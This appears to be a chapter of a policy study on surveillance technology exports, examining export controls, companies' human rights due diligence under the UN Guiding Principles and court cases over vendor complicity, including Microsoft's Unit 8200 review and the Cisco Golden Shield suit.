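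China's police would probably not need 115,000 of the best chips. By the earlier estimate, about 330 Nvidia H100s could transcribe a million phone calls an hour, and many older or Chinese chips could do the same work more slowly. Chinese developers have also learned to get more from weaker hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after earlier American restrictions.

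### American sales to Chinese police

In September 2025 the Associated Press published the most detailed investigation so far of what American companies had sold to China's police. Its reporters, Dake Kang and Yael Grauer, used leaked emails from a Chinese surveillance contractor, confidential company and government documents, and procurement records. They concluded that American companies had played a far larger part in designing and building China's surveillance system than the public knew.

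IBM, whose work was central to the account, worked with the Chinese defence contractor Huadi in 2009 on designs for a national police intelligence system. The leaked emails also concerned Landasoft, a Chinese company that had sold police IBM's i2 software, which maps links between people. The Associated Press reported that Landasoft later copied i2 and used it as the basis for predictive policing software in Xinjiang. IBM said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014, had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and was not responsible for any later misuse of old systems.

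The investigation also covered hardware and laboratory supplies. Dell had used its Chinese social media account in 2019 to advertise a laptop with software for "all-race recognition". Thermo Fisher, an American laboratory supplier, had marketed DNA test kits to Chinese police as suited to Uyghurs and Tibetans. Companies that replied generally said they had complied with export controls.

They may well have done so, because the American crime-control list leaves out general-purpose equipment and software. The following month, the Associated Press reported that American administrations of both parties had allowed such sales to the Chinese police and surveillance companies, and had sometimes helped arrange them.

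Leaked emails and contracts are strong evidence of who sold what, but weaker evidence that a particular American product led to a particular person's detention, because police combined these products with their own records, Chinese software and home visits. The reporters found that American sales slowed considerably after 2019, but Chinese companies had by then built on the technology and sometimes replaced it.

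Timing matters for the fourth condition. A control imposed in 2009 might have denied the police a design they could not easily have produced themselves. By 2019 they had the design, the databases and domestic suppliers. Controls therefore probably work best early, when governments have the least evidence of abuse.

### China as an exporter

A company that loses a sale because of export controls often argues that a Chinese competitor will make it instead. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2025) measured how much countries buy from China. They collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and other sources. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

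They found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest led to the imports. American exports showed no similar bias towards undemocratic governments. In case American companies were hiding embarrassing sales, the economists also repeated the comparison without the United States, and the results barely changed.

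China accounted for about 15% of all the deals in the study, a smaller lead than the argument about Chinese competitors implies. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States, so about two thirds were with other countries. If those countries and the United States controlled their exports together, they could affect a large part of the market, although buyers could respond by ordering more from China.

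These figures count deals regardless of size, so a contract to watch a whole city counts the same as one for a single building. They include sales between private companies, and police may never have used many of the products. They also end in 2021, so they don't cover the latest Chinese products or the effects of more recent controls.

Police demand also seems to improve the Chinese companies' technology. A company that wins a police contract gets money and may also get access to huge collections of video and identity photographs. Its engineers can use the data to improve face recognition, then apply what they learn to products for shops, banks or foreign governments. In *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) summarise their earlier research as showing that the Chinese government's demand for face recognition for political repression contributed to innovation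 at the technological frontier.

If export controls stop Western companies from selling to the Xinjiang police, Chinese companies may get more contracts and data, which could help them sell better products abroad later. The effect is probably modest, because Chinese companies already dominated their home market for cameras and face recognition. Western governments also can't stop Chinese companies from exporting. They can only limit the foreign parts those companies receive, or persuade other governments not to buy.

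### What imperfect controls can still achieve

Export controls can reduce surveillance without making it impossible. A police force that waits a year for a replacement system does less surveillance that year. The street camera in the earlier example produced about ten false alerts a day, so a year's delay would prevent about 3,650 of them. It might also prevent correct alerts that would have helped the police arrest activists. But the delay also does harm when the watch list includes people planning real attacks.

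Higher prices affect poor governments more than rich ones. Some contractors in Myanmar reportedly found Chinese face recognition licences too expensive. A control that raised prices could therefore reduce the quality or extent of surveillance there, but it would have much less effect on China, which can subsidise its suppliers. Cheaper software could also make more mistakes, which would harm residents.

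Some products quickly lose their value without the supplier's help. Spyware depends on flaws in phones that Apple and Google keep repairing, so a customer that stops receiving updates may soon be unable to hack new phones. Nvidia has made a similar point about smuggled chips, which it does not service or support. But a street camera can keep recording for years after its manufacturer leaves the market. Rented services fall in between because a customer may have time to move its data, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do when Microsoft restricted the unit's services.

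Listing can also make a company unattractive to investors and partners. After the United States listed NSO Group in 2021, the American defence contractor L3Harris discussed buying its technology, then abandoned the talks in 2022 when the White House objected. NSO survived, but the stigma removed an obvious way to resolve its financial difficulties. Stigma has less effect on a company like Hikvision, whose most important customers include the Chinese government, because that government's own conduct led to the listing.

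Licensing also creates records. Human Rights Watch could identify the Bulgarian and Polish sales only because exporters had to apply for permission and officials had to report it. No equivalent record exists for the face recognition software that police use in Kashmir, and its supplier remains unknown. Even if officials approved every application, a licence requirement could help a journalist or a court find out who sold a system, as long as governments released the data.

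Records can also protect officials and exporters from criticism. Poland's ministry could point to a completed human rights assessment, and a company with a licence can tell its shareholders that the government approved the sale. If officials almost never refuse a licence, licensing may make a harmful sale look more respectable.

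## What vendors are expected to do

A company that sells face search software or cloud storage to an army in a contested region usually needs no export licence, so the decision to sell is mostly its own. Several international standards describe how it should decide. They are voluntary, but investors and campaign groups use them to judge companies, and lawmakers have copied parts of them into law.

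The most influential standards are the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, every company, whatever its size and wherever it operates, should avoid violating human rights and deal with any harm it is involved in. This applies even where the local government doesn't respect human rights. In an armed conflict, companies should also respect the laws of war.

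### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

What a company should do depends on its relation to the harm.

| Relation | Example | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own guards take residents' photographs and fingerprints without lawful authority | Stop | Yes |
| Contributes to it | It adapts its software so that police can search for members of a minority | Stop its own part, and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Yes, for its share |
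| Is directly linked to it | Police buy its standard camera from a wholesaler and use it to track worshippers | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider leaving if that fails | No, though it may choose to help |

Leverage is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A vendor may have it because the customer needs updates, spare parts or a new contract. A vendor with too little leverage can work with others to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would hurt the people affected. John Ruggie, the Harvard political scientist who wrote the Principles, insisted that leaving must be an option, particularly when the abuse is severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time (Ruggie 2016).

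Companies have a strong interest in being classed as directly linked to harm rather than as contributing to it, because a linked company owes no remedy, as the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo (2017) point out. The line between the two categories is blurred. Under the OECD Guidelines, a similar standard from a group of mostly wealthy countries, a contribution must be substantial, meaning that the company causes, facilitates or incentivises the other party's abuse. In 2017 Ruggie added that a company's position can change over time. He suggested looking at how far it enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and what it did to reduce it. A vendor that was only linked to abuse may become a contributor if it reads reports of the abuse and keeps selling.

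### Human rights due diligence in a conflict

A company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing the harm its business might do, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it publicly. It should start before it signs a contract, which is often its best chance to set conditions. It should also consult the people affected. A vendor could talk to residents of Hebron, but meeting residents of Xinjiang could endanger them, so there it should consult independent experts and human rights defenders instead.

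Companies should carry out more thorough due diligence in areas of conflict, because they run a greater risk there of helping armed forces to commit serious abuses. The Principles recommend that companies treat that risk as a legal compliance issue. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), a guide by the UN Development Programme and a UN working group, explains that a company should look at its effects on the conflict as well as on people, since a business can prolong violence without mistreating anyone itself.

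In an ordinary assessment of a camera network, a vendor might ask whether strangers could hack the footage and how often the software confuses two faces. In an occupied town, it would also have to ask whether the cameras let the army hold the town with fewer soldiers, and so for longer, which means that even a perfectly accurate and secure system could fail the assessment.

### Where cameras, face search and cloud storage fall

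At first, a camera maker is normally directly linked to the harm rather than contributing to it, because it sells a general product, often through an importer, and the police decide where to point it. *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, from the responsible-business consultancy BSR, accepts that vendors often can't see who ends up with their products and advises them to get their sales partners to look into it. The maker moves towards contributing if it keeps filling a distributor's orders after learning that the distributor supplies police in an occupied area, or if it advertises its cameras for picking out an ethnic group.

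The developer of a one-to-many face search system is closer to contributing from the start, because the product exists to identify people. *Facing the Risk*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that developers bear some responsibility even though they don't decide how customers use the software. The case for responsibility is clearest if the developer's engineers load the watch list or adjust the match threshold for a particular checkpoint, and weaker if the police bought a general program from a reseller and set it up themselves.

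Cloud hosts are the hardest to classify. Renting ordinary storage to a defence ministry looks like a direct link at most. Building a separate area for an intelligence unit's intercepted calls looks more like a contribution if the host knew or should have known what the area was for. Microsoft's position on Unit 8200 depends largely on whether it knew or should have known this.

Vendors seldom cause the harm themselves, but they can if they operate the system as well as supply it. At food distribution sites in Gaza, American analysts reportedly watched face recognition footage alongside Israeli soldiers. If that is right, and the surveillance was unlawful, their employer carried out part of it. The company that ran the sites has denied gathering intelligence.

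### The OECD Guidelines and the American guidance

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises describe the same relations in nearly the same words (OECD Watch, *Commentary Ch. IV Paragraph 42*). SIPRI notes that the Guidelines also apply to companies that develop, finance, sell or license technology, and that these companies should assess the harm their technology might do. This plainly covers products that need no export licence.

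The Guidelines also have a complaints system, which the UN Principles lack. Each government that has signed up to them runs an office called a National Contact Point, which can mediate and publish its conclusions but can't order a company to do anything. In 2015 the British office found that Gamma International, the company behind FinFisher spyware, had not done adequate human rights due diligence, although it could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. Israel, Morocco and the Netherlands have signed up to the Guidelines, but China, India and Russia have not.

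In September 2020 the US State Department published voluntary guidance for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. It is more practical than the UN Principles and advises companies to work out how the buyer could misuse a product before selling it, study the buyer's record and the country's surveillance laws, and look into any resellers. It also suggests removing risky functions or reserving a contractual right to withhold updates and support. The guidance covers biometric identification and data analysis, which the main control lists largely leave out, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

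### Does an export licence settle the matter?

According to SIPRI, arms manufacturers have argued that their main duty is to apply for an export licence, and that the government that grants it is responsible for judging the human rights risk. This argument has some merit, because a government can use its embassies and intelligence agencies to learn things about a foreign police force that a software company can't. Voters can also hold ministers, but not a company's board, to account for a sale.

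The UN Principles contradict the argument, because a company's responsibility goes beyond compliance with national law. Austria, Ireland and Mexico made the same point in a 2023 paper for the members of the Arms Trade Treaty, saying that the responsibility applies whether or not a company has a licence. On this view, due diligence continues during and after licensing.

The practical case against the licence defence seems even stronger. An official assesses a sale once, on the information in the application, while the vendor may hear from the customer every week for years. If police in Rabat ask for help setting up equipment in Laayoune, the vendor's support staff will know about it long before the licensing authority does. EU governments refused only about 4% of the surveillance exports they decided on in 2024, so a licence is weak evidence that a sale is safe.

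The defence is also unavailable to companies that sell face search software or street cameras, because they usually have no licence to point to.

### The EU's due diligence directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) turned part of the Principles into EU law. It requires large companies to look for and address harm to human rights in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chain of activities". Its annex lists arbitrary interference with privacy among the abuses, so the directive seems at first to be well suited to regulating surveillance.

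On the sales side, the chain covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf, not what the final customer does with the product. A Dutch camera maker would have to check a distributor acting on its behalf, but not the police who installed the camera at Damascus Gate.

After considerable debate, the EU also excluded from the directive the distribution, transport and storage of products under dual-use or arms export controls, once a government has authorised the export. This nearly writes the licence defence into law. The exclusion affects surveillance less than it may seem to, because the directive would not have covered the customer's use of the product anyway. But it leaves makers of the most intrusive tools, such as spyware, with fewer duties over distribution than makers of ordinary cameras.

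The sales side of the definition mentions products but not services, so a cloud host's customers appear to fall outside it. A lawyer could still argue that storing intercepted calls on the host's servers is part of the host's own operations, which the directive covers. No court has ruled on this because companies don't have to comply yet.

The EU has since postponed the directive twice and narrowed its scope. The 2024 version applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above 450 million euros, according to the European Parliament's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*. An amendment of February 2026 raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover there exceeds 1.5 billion euros. Member states originally had until July 2026 to write the rules into national law. According to the Belgian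 law firm Eubelius, they now have until 26 July 2028, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

Microsoft is large enough to be covered. TKH Group, the parent of the Dutch camera maker whose products Amnesty International found in East Jerusalem, had a turnover of about 1.7 billion euros in 2024, so it would barely be covered and could fall below the threshold by selling a division. Hikvision had revenue of 92 billion yuan (roughly 12 billion euros) that year, so it would be covered only if about an eighth of that came from the EU. Specialist surveillance companies are usually much too small to be covered, although a firm with 50 employees can supply the software for a whole city's checkpoints.

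Under the amended text, the Commission must consider by July 2031 whether to return to the lower thresholds and whether to cover companies in high-risk sectors. For surveillance, a sector test would make more sense than a size test. The UN Principles apply to small companies too, and their commentary acknowledges that some small companies can do severe harm.

### Microsoft's investment in AnyVision

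In June 2019 Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12, joined a $74 million investment in the Israeli face recognition company AnyVision. AnyVision agreed to follow Microsoft's face recognition principles, which ruled out surveillance that infringes democratic freedoms. That October, NBC News reported that AnyVision's software powered a secret military project to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. AnyVision disputed the report. Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate.

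The two companies announced the audit's findings in March 2020. The auditors confirmed that AnyVision's software was in use at crossings between Israel and the West Bank. They concluded that it did not power the mass surveillance programme that the press had described, and never had, so they could not establish that AnyVision had broken its pledge. Microsoft still sold its stake and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition, explaining that a small shareholder has much less control over sensitive technology than the company that makes it.

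The companies published a short statement instead of the audit, so outsiders can't tell which systems the auditors examined or whether they spoke to NBC's sources. The auditors also applied a narrow test, because the pledge concerned unacceptable surveillance, and a one-to-one check at a crossing could pass. Under the UN Principles, they would also have had to consider what the check meant for workers who could not reach their jobs without it.

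Microsoft was probably right that a minority shareholder has little control, but it gave up what influence it had when it sold its stake. It could have kept the stake and pressed for a public audit of the crossings, though AnyVision might have refused. In July 2021, AnyVision raised $235 million from other investors.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Five years later Microsoft faced similar allegations about its own products. By May 2025 employees and campaigners were accusing it of helping the Israeli military to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) replied that it and an outside firm it hired had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers,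 or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied.

In August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 kept its archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, so those gaps did not explain why the review had missed it. Microsoft announced a second review nine days later and again hired Covington & Burling.

On 25 September Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said the company's principles are not to provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and not to read customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers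 had therefore worked only from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

This undermines the May finding. The storage contracts, bills and emails belonged to Microsoft, and many must have existed in May. The first reviewers either did not look at them closely or did not see what they meant. Microsoft attributes the difference to the Guardian's "additional and precise allegations", which is plausible, but if it needs a newspaper to tell it where to look, it is not yet doing the continuous checking that the UN Principles call for.

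#### The June 2026 summary

In June 2026 Microsoft declared the investigation finished. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company reported that Covington's findings had not changed since September, and announced five measures:

- A stronger review of national security work before Microsoft signs a contract.
- A closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
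- Regular reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security when circumstances change, with more due diligence in areas of conflict.
- More guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products.
- A channel called "Trusted Technology Review", through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The first measure is probably the most useful because it applies while Microsoft can still refuse the work. The second addresses a problem few outside companies have discussed. An engineer with an Israeli security clearance may not be allowed to tell managers in the United States what a project is for. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's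 work. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, as did several managers. Microsoft mentioned none of this in its summary.

Microsoft also did not say which services it had cut off, and it has not released Covington's report. EFF, an American digital rights group, praised Microsoft for acting but criticised it for withholding this information. In May, EFF had joined other groups in a letter asking for the full findings. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes an earlier letter in which six groups urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and end those that contributed to abuses.

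The largest omission concerns the people whose calls were in the archive. Microsoft's summary uses the UN's three relations to describe its general policy but does not say which applies to Unit 8200. If Microsoft was only linked to the surveillance, it owes the callers only an effort to stop it. If its engineers contributed to the surveillance by building the separate area, it should help provide a remedy. Microsoft's new reporting channel is for employees, and none of the five measures gives Palestinians a way to complain.

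### The camera makers, Amazon and Google

Amnesty International asked TKH Security and Hikvision what they had done to keep their cameras from contributing to abuses in East Jerusalem. Hikvision did not reply. TKH's chief executive wrote that the company had more than 500 distributors and no access to the cameras or their data. He did not say what human rights checks the company made or why it had stopped dealing with its Israeli distributor in August 2019. Amnesty concluded that both companies had failed to do adequate due diligence.

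The UN Principles don't require a company to check 500 distributors equally thoroughly. A company with too many partners to examine should start where the risk of harm is greatest, and a distributor selling security cameras in Jerusalem would be near the top of most lists. TKH's lack of access to the cameras is a better explanation of what it can do now than of what it did before selling them.

Amazon and Google have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about 1.2 billion dollars. They agreed to build data centres in Israel, which makes government data harder for foreign regulators to reach than it was on Microsoft's Dutch servers. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from Israeli government documents, that the contract bars both companies from cutting off government bodies, even if those bodies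 break the companies' terms of service. The reporters also described a secret system of coded payments to alert Israel if a foreign court obtained its data. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

If the reporting is accurate, Amazon and Google gave up their leverage before the work began by promising never to suspend service. They can still complain to the customer, but the customer has little reason to listen. Microsoft had no such contract and was able to act about seven weeks after the Guardian's report.

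### Does it matter if one vendor leaves?

Vendors often argue that a customer they turn away will buy from someone else. The Microsoft case offers some support for this. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the archive to Amazon, and the data appeared to leave the EU soon after the August report. The Decoder, again citing Globes, reports that the ministry's technical units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google by May 2026.

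Microsoft's timing made it easier for the military to move its data. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and the cut-off. Moving all 11,500 terabytes in that time would have taken a continuous connection of about 21 gigabits a second, which a large cloud customer can easily get. The archive may also have been smaller, since some of the data may have belonged to other units. Vendors that want a suspension to matter have to act before the customer can move its data, but they also have to give it a fair chance to answer. Microsoft says it gave the ministry an opportunity to show that it was following the rules.

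A more serious version of the argument is that leaving can make things worse, a possibility the UN Principles allow for. If the archive moved from a vendor that was willing to cut off the unit to one that had promised not to, the callers may now have less protection. A vendor with influence should therefore use it before leaving. But Microsoft has published no evidence that it obtained any safeguards for Palestinians during its roughly four years of work with the unit.

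Like export controls, a vendor's exit has the most effect when the product is hard to replace or depends on the vendor's updates, and when the vendor leaves before the customer has built anything around the product.

Even where a vendor's exit would change nothing on the ground, the prospect of a competitor taking its place is a weak reason to stay. A contractor who builds an illegal prison can't excuse the work by saying that a competitor would have built it. The UN Principles ask a company to stop its own contribution, whether or not the harm continues. And if every vendor sells because it expects the others to, that expectation comes true. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech project on technology companies, suggests instead that companies influence their peers as well as their customers. EFF has already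 asked Amazon and Google to follow Microsoft's example.

### Supervising customers without reading their files

Cloud companies also argue that they cannot police abuse in files they are not allowed to read. There are good reasons for this restriction, because an exception for suspected abuse would leave very few customers protected. If Microsoft could open a defence ministry's files whenever it suspected abuse, it could also open a Palestinian human rights group's files, and governments would soon ask it to.

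A vendor can learn a lot without opening the customer's files. It knows who the customer is, which services they use and how much, and what they asked its engineers to build. If Unit 8200 paid a cloud company to transcribe a million two-minute calls an hour, the monthly bill would show about 24 million hours of speech. The vendor wouldn't know what anyone had said, but it could reasonably ask why an intelligence unit needed so much transcription, and suspend the service if the answer was unconvincing.

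Microsoft reached its September finding against the defence ministry without looking at a single recording, which shows that this method can work. But storage bills can't establish whether the calls came from suspects or from everyone; reporters learned from intelligence officers that the unit monitored the population at large. Vendors could narrow this gap with contracts that require a high-risk customer to describe a system's purpose in writing and let an independent auditor with the right security clearance inspect it. Many armies would refuse, which would be useful for a vendor to know before signing.

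A customer can avoid most of this supervision by running the software on its own computers, where the vendor can't see logins and often sends no bills after the first. Downloadable AI models make this easier, since an army can rent computing power and do its own transcription. The vendor's influence over such products depends almost entirely on the checks it makes before the sale.

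## When vendors can be held liable in court

A company that ignores the UN Guiding Principles may lose investors, but no court will punish it for that alone. Complicity is a legal charge that can send an executive to prison or make a company pay damages. It covers far fewer cases than the Principles do, because a prosecutor has to connect the vendor to a crime. Under the Principles, a camera maker should act even if its only link to abuse is a wholesaler.

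### What makes a vendor complicit

Under international law, a vendor is complicit only if someone else commits a crime, the vendor's help has a substantial effect on that crime, and the vendor has the necessary state of mind.

Torture, enforced disappearance and the murder of civilians in war are international crimes. Surveillance usually isn't, even when it violates privacy, so victims normally have to show what police or soldiers did with the information. A Palestinian whose calls were in Unit 8200's archive would need evidence that the recordings led to something like an unlawful killing. Lawyers might also argue that mass surveillance of one ethnic group is part of the crime of persecution, but that theory is largely untested against vendors.

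Substantial help can take many forms, including ordinary goods. *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cites the following precedents. An international court for Sierra Leone convicted Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, of helping rebels who committed atrocities, partly by giving them satellite phones and radio operators. A court for Rwanda convicted an army chaplain who had pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers, who then killed them. Face search similarly identifies people to armed men, although a software developer is much further from the scene than the chaplain was.

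The judges also considered whether the customer could have managed without the vendor's help. According to the plaintiffs, China could not have built the system itself at the time. An export ban is therefore more effective, and a complicity case stronger, when the product is hard to replace. A company that sold street cameras similar to many others on the market would have a better defence.

Two cases from the 1940s show that a seller's liability can depend on what the seller knew. A British military court convicted the owner of a chemical firm and his deputy of supplying poison gas to the SS, because they knew that the SS would use it to kill people. An American tribunal acquitted managers of another company that had sold gas to German security forces, because the evidence did not show that they knew its purpose.

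### Knowledge or purpose

Courts disagree about whether a supplier must only know that it is helping a crime or must also intend to help. Under the knowledge test, the supplier need only have been aware of a substantial likelihood that its help would assist a crime. It doesn't have to know which crime, and judges can infer awareness from widespread news reports. Under the purpose test, the supplier must have acted in order to facilitate the crime. This is much harder to prove against a company, because companies usually sell things to make money.

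Victims of apartheid accused IBM of supplying computers and software that the South African government used to produce identity documents and strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. In 2009 a trial judge found that this, if true, would be substantial help. The federal appeals court in New York, which requires a company to have acted with the purpose of aiding the abuse, rejected the claim in 2015 because the allegations did not establish that purpose. The plaintiffs would have had a much stronger case in a court that requires only knowledge. If IBM designed software to produce those documents, as they alleged, it almost certainly knew what the documents were for.

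The purpose test comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Ninth Circuit preferred the knowledge test, which tribunals had applied since the 1940s, and treated the treaty's wording as a political compromise. Some lawyers interpret "purpose" in the treaty to include awareness that a crime will follow in the ordinary course of events, which would nearly erase the difference between the two tests. This matters to executives whose products soldiers use in the West Bank or occupied Ukraine, because the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in both places and can try individuals, though not companies.

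### The Golden Shield suit

In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American networking equipment maker Cisco in California. The plaintiffs in the appeal were thirteen Chinese nationals and one American. They said that Chinese police had used a surveillance network called the Golden Shield to identify them or their relatives, then detained and tortured them, and that one plaintiff's relative had died from a beating in custody.

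According to the complaint, Cisco designed much of the network and built software that recognised patterns in Falun Gong members' internet activity. The plaintiffs said that the system connected databases across the country and kept constantly updated profiles of individual practitioners, which police used in interrogations, for example to threaten people's relatives. They also alleged that Cisco's engineers in San Jose maintained the system and that the company trained the officers who used it.

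The strongest allegations about Cisco's state of mind relied on its own documents. One presentation reportedly listed *douzheng* among the project's main purposes. The plaintiffs translate this Communist Party term as "violent struggle" and say it refers to campaigns of persecution and torture. In resolutions between 2002 and 2010, shareholders had also raised concerns about abuses.

Cisco denied the allegations and said it did not customise its products to help governments repress people. In court it argued that police could use its tools lawfully, and that the plaintiffs had not linked the abuses in China to anything it did in California. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judges assumed they were, as they must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before trial.

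The trial judge dismissed the suit against Cisco in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in July 2023. It applied the knowledge test and found that the allegations met it. The judges added that the allegations would probably meet the purpose test too, because Cisco allegedly won its contracts by tailoring its products to the persecution. A company can therefore have both a commercial motive and a criminal purpose if the crime is what the customer is paying for.

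Cisco also pointed out that American export rules did not prohibit such sales. The judges replied that because those rules don't cover networking equipment, they can't protect its sellers from other laws. Judge Morgan Christen agreed with much of the legal analysis but would have dismissed most of the case, because a verdict would have required an American court to find that China's government had violated international law.

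### The Supreme Court's two holdings

On 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The justices decided two questions by different votes.

| Law | Who can sue | Holding | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute (1789) | Foreigners | Courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law | 6–3 |
| Torture Victim Protection Act (1991) | Victims of torture or their families, including Americans | The law does not cover people who aid and abet torture | 8–1 |

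The Alien Tort Statute lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law, but it doesn't specify which violations people can sue over. In 2004 the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise a few claims with great caution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett later wrote for the majority that judges may no longer do so. Only claims resembling three offences known in the 18th century may survive: piracy, attacks on ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct, a government's promise of safe passage.

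Barrett's main reason was that Congress, not judges, has the power to create rights to sue. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to define offences against international law. Judges should therefore not allow such suits if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want them. There always is such a reason in these cases, because a suit about a foreign government's crimes can affect foreign policy. Congress had also passed a narrower law on torture in 1991.

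Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson on this question, accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. Congress had not rejected that decision in the 22 years since. She also argued that judges could deal with foreign policy case by case. In this case, Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not filed a brief objecting to the suit.

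Her argument is persuasive in this suit because a trial of an American company would probably have added little to the tension with Beijing. It would be weaker in suits by residents of the West Bank or Kashmir. If judges relied on the government's public criticism of other countries, victims of America's rivals would find it easier to sue than victims of its friends. The majority avoids this unequal treatment by excluding both groups.

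The 1991 law lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture on behalf of a foreign state. The majority held that "subjects" means causing the torture, not helping from one or more steps away. Someone who orders torture can still be liable. Kagan and Jackson agreed with the result, but not with the majority's suggestion that Congress must use the words "aiding and abetting". Only Sotomayor would have let the claim against two Cisco executives proceed. She gave the example of an informant whose information lets a torturer exploit a victim's weaknesses. The plaintiffs said the Golden Shield did something similar.

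The ruling did not decide whether complicity requires knowledge or purpose, although the plaintiffs' *Brief in Opposition* (Hoffman, Sweetser and colleagues, 2025) had raised the question. American courts may now rarely have a reason to answer it.

### Routes that remain in the United States

David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who supported the plaintiffs in court, argues in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that the decision effectively permits American companies to help repressive governments by freeing them from civil liability for complicity under federal law. That goes a little too far, because some routes to liability remain, and the Alien Tort Statute was already a narrow one. By 2022 foreigners had filed only about 300 suits under the statute, and 52 had succeeded. But some defendants had paid millions of dollars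 to settle. The law firm White & Case, in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), expects that such settlements may decrease.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) identifies three remaining kinds of claim:

- Torture victims can still sue individual torturers and the people who gave the orders, but this does not reach a company.
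- A federal law against human trafficking covers forced labour, including some businesses that knowingly profit from it. It might matter in Xinjiang, where officials used police data to choose people for factory work, but a software vendor could reply that it had no part in the labour programme.
- Plaintiffs can bring ordinary claims for injury under foreign law. The difficulty is that the relevant law may be that of the government that ordered the surveillance. A Uyghur might have to show that the vendor had violated Chinese law.

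Scheffer also mentions suits in state courts. In *Cisco Systems*, a commentary that welcomes the decision, Olson (2026) points out that Congress could create a new right to sue. A law covering vendors that knowingly adapt their products for persecution would answer Barrett's main objection.

### The French cases over Libya and Egypt

French investigators have gone further against surveillance vendors by using criminal law. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Libya equipment for intercepting and analysing communications. In October 2011 the French League for Human Rights and FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, filed a complaint accusing the company of complicity in torture under Muammar Gaddafi.

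The Paris prosecutor's office found insufficient grounds to investigate Amesys in March 2012. But in France, unlike in the United States, victims and certain organisations can take a criminal complaint to an investigating judge without the prosecutor's agreement. A judge opened an investigation that May, and an appeal court let it continue in 2013. Libyan victims joined the case and testified. *Amesys and two of its executives*, a case file by TRIAL International, a Swiss group that works on international crimes, reports that dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016. They reportedly showed that the services had used the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents.

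Investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees in June and July 2021. In November 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives, including its former chief Philippe Vannier, but cancelled those against the employees. The court later ordered the judges to carry out some further inquiries requested by the defence and the prosecutor, and the judges appointed a technical expert.

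A separate investigation concerns Nexa Technologies, the successor to Amesys, and its 2014 sale of surveillance equipment to Egypt. It followed a complaint that FIDH and its partners filed in 2017. As Elzas (2021) reported in *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*, judges charged three current and former Nexa executives with complicity in torture and forced disappearances.

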